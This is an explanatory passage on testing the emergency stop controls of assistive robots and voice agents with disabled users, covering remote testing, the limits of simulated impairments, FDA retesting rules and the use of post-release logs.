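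Remote sessions can save disabled people a tiring journey and let a team see the person's own chair, bed and switches. But the results may differ from those in a laboratory. *Remote synchronous usability testing of public access defibrillators during social distancing* reports that people in remote sessions took about as long to switch on a defibrillator as people tested in person, but were slower to give the shock. A team should not average times from the two settings together.

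If a group is still too small for useful statistics, the team can publish each person's result separately, along with their abilities and the control they used. Five such cases are more useful to a therapist than an 80% success rate among five people.

### Why blindfolds and gloves are not enough

Testing a stop control with blindfolded volunteers could underestimate or overestimate how well blind people would use it, and nobody can tell in advance which error is larger. Volunteers could do worse because they have just lost their sight and lack the skill of finding controls by touch, which a blind person may have practised for decades. They could do better because they saw the room before putting on the blindfold. They also know their sight will return in an hour, and they don't have a screen reader running or one hand on a cane, as a blind person might.

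Gloves worn to simulate impaired hands also don't reproduce tremor, spasm or the tiredness that makes a weak press weaker in the evening. An able-bodied tester in a wheelchair can still lean forward, and might stand up if frightened.

A team could measure the difference between disabled people and people with simulated impairments by giving both groups the same task, as Martínez-Isasi, Jorge-Soto and colleagues (2021) did with blind and blindfolded people in *Performing Simulated Basic Life Support without Seeing*. Simulating sight loss is still useful for teaching medical students and helping people understand someone else's sight loss, according to *Opportunities and Limitations of a Gaze-Contingent Display to Simulate Visual Field Loss*.

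### Fixing faults and testing again

After a failed test, the FDA accepts an added warning or more training only if a new test shows that the change works. A design change is usually better because people forget their training and may not have the manual with them. The new test can be limited to the parts that the change affects.

A change that looks small may greatly affect the stop control. In an example from FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), enlarging a drug pump's reservoir does not call for a new user test, but replacing its simple screen with a touchscreen does. Updating a voice agent's speech recogniser is more like switching to the touchscreen, because it can change whose "stop" the agent understands.

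The new test should also use new participants, since those who took part before will expect the emergency. If the group is too small to supply new participants, earlier ones can return after several months to face a different fault, and the team should report their results separately.

### Learning from use after release

A product gets more use at home than any laboratory test can give it. If 200 people press their stop switch once a day, in a check before their first meal, the logs will record 73,000 presses in a year. These presses are calm and expected, so they are weak evidence of how well the switch works for someone who is panicking.

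The logs can, however, reveal a slow decline that might otherwise go unnoticed until the user fails to stop the robot. Someone with a progressive disease might take one second to respond to the prompt in January and three seconds in June. The robot could then reduce its speed and suggest that a therapist check the switch.

Logs from real emergencies may not record failed attempts to stop the machine, and they can't show why a user gave up on the robot. The company needs an easy way for users and carers to report such cases, and should ask people who stop using the product why they did. The FDA warns against relying on people's own reports alone, because they can be incomplete or wrong, so it helps to have logs as well.

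A company needs to know something about its users to compare groups of them. Users should be free to withhold this information and to switch off recordings in their homes. The company can still compare users by the settings they choose, such as a screen reader or an external switch.
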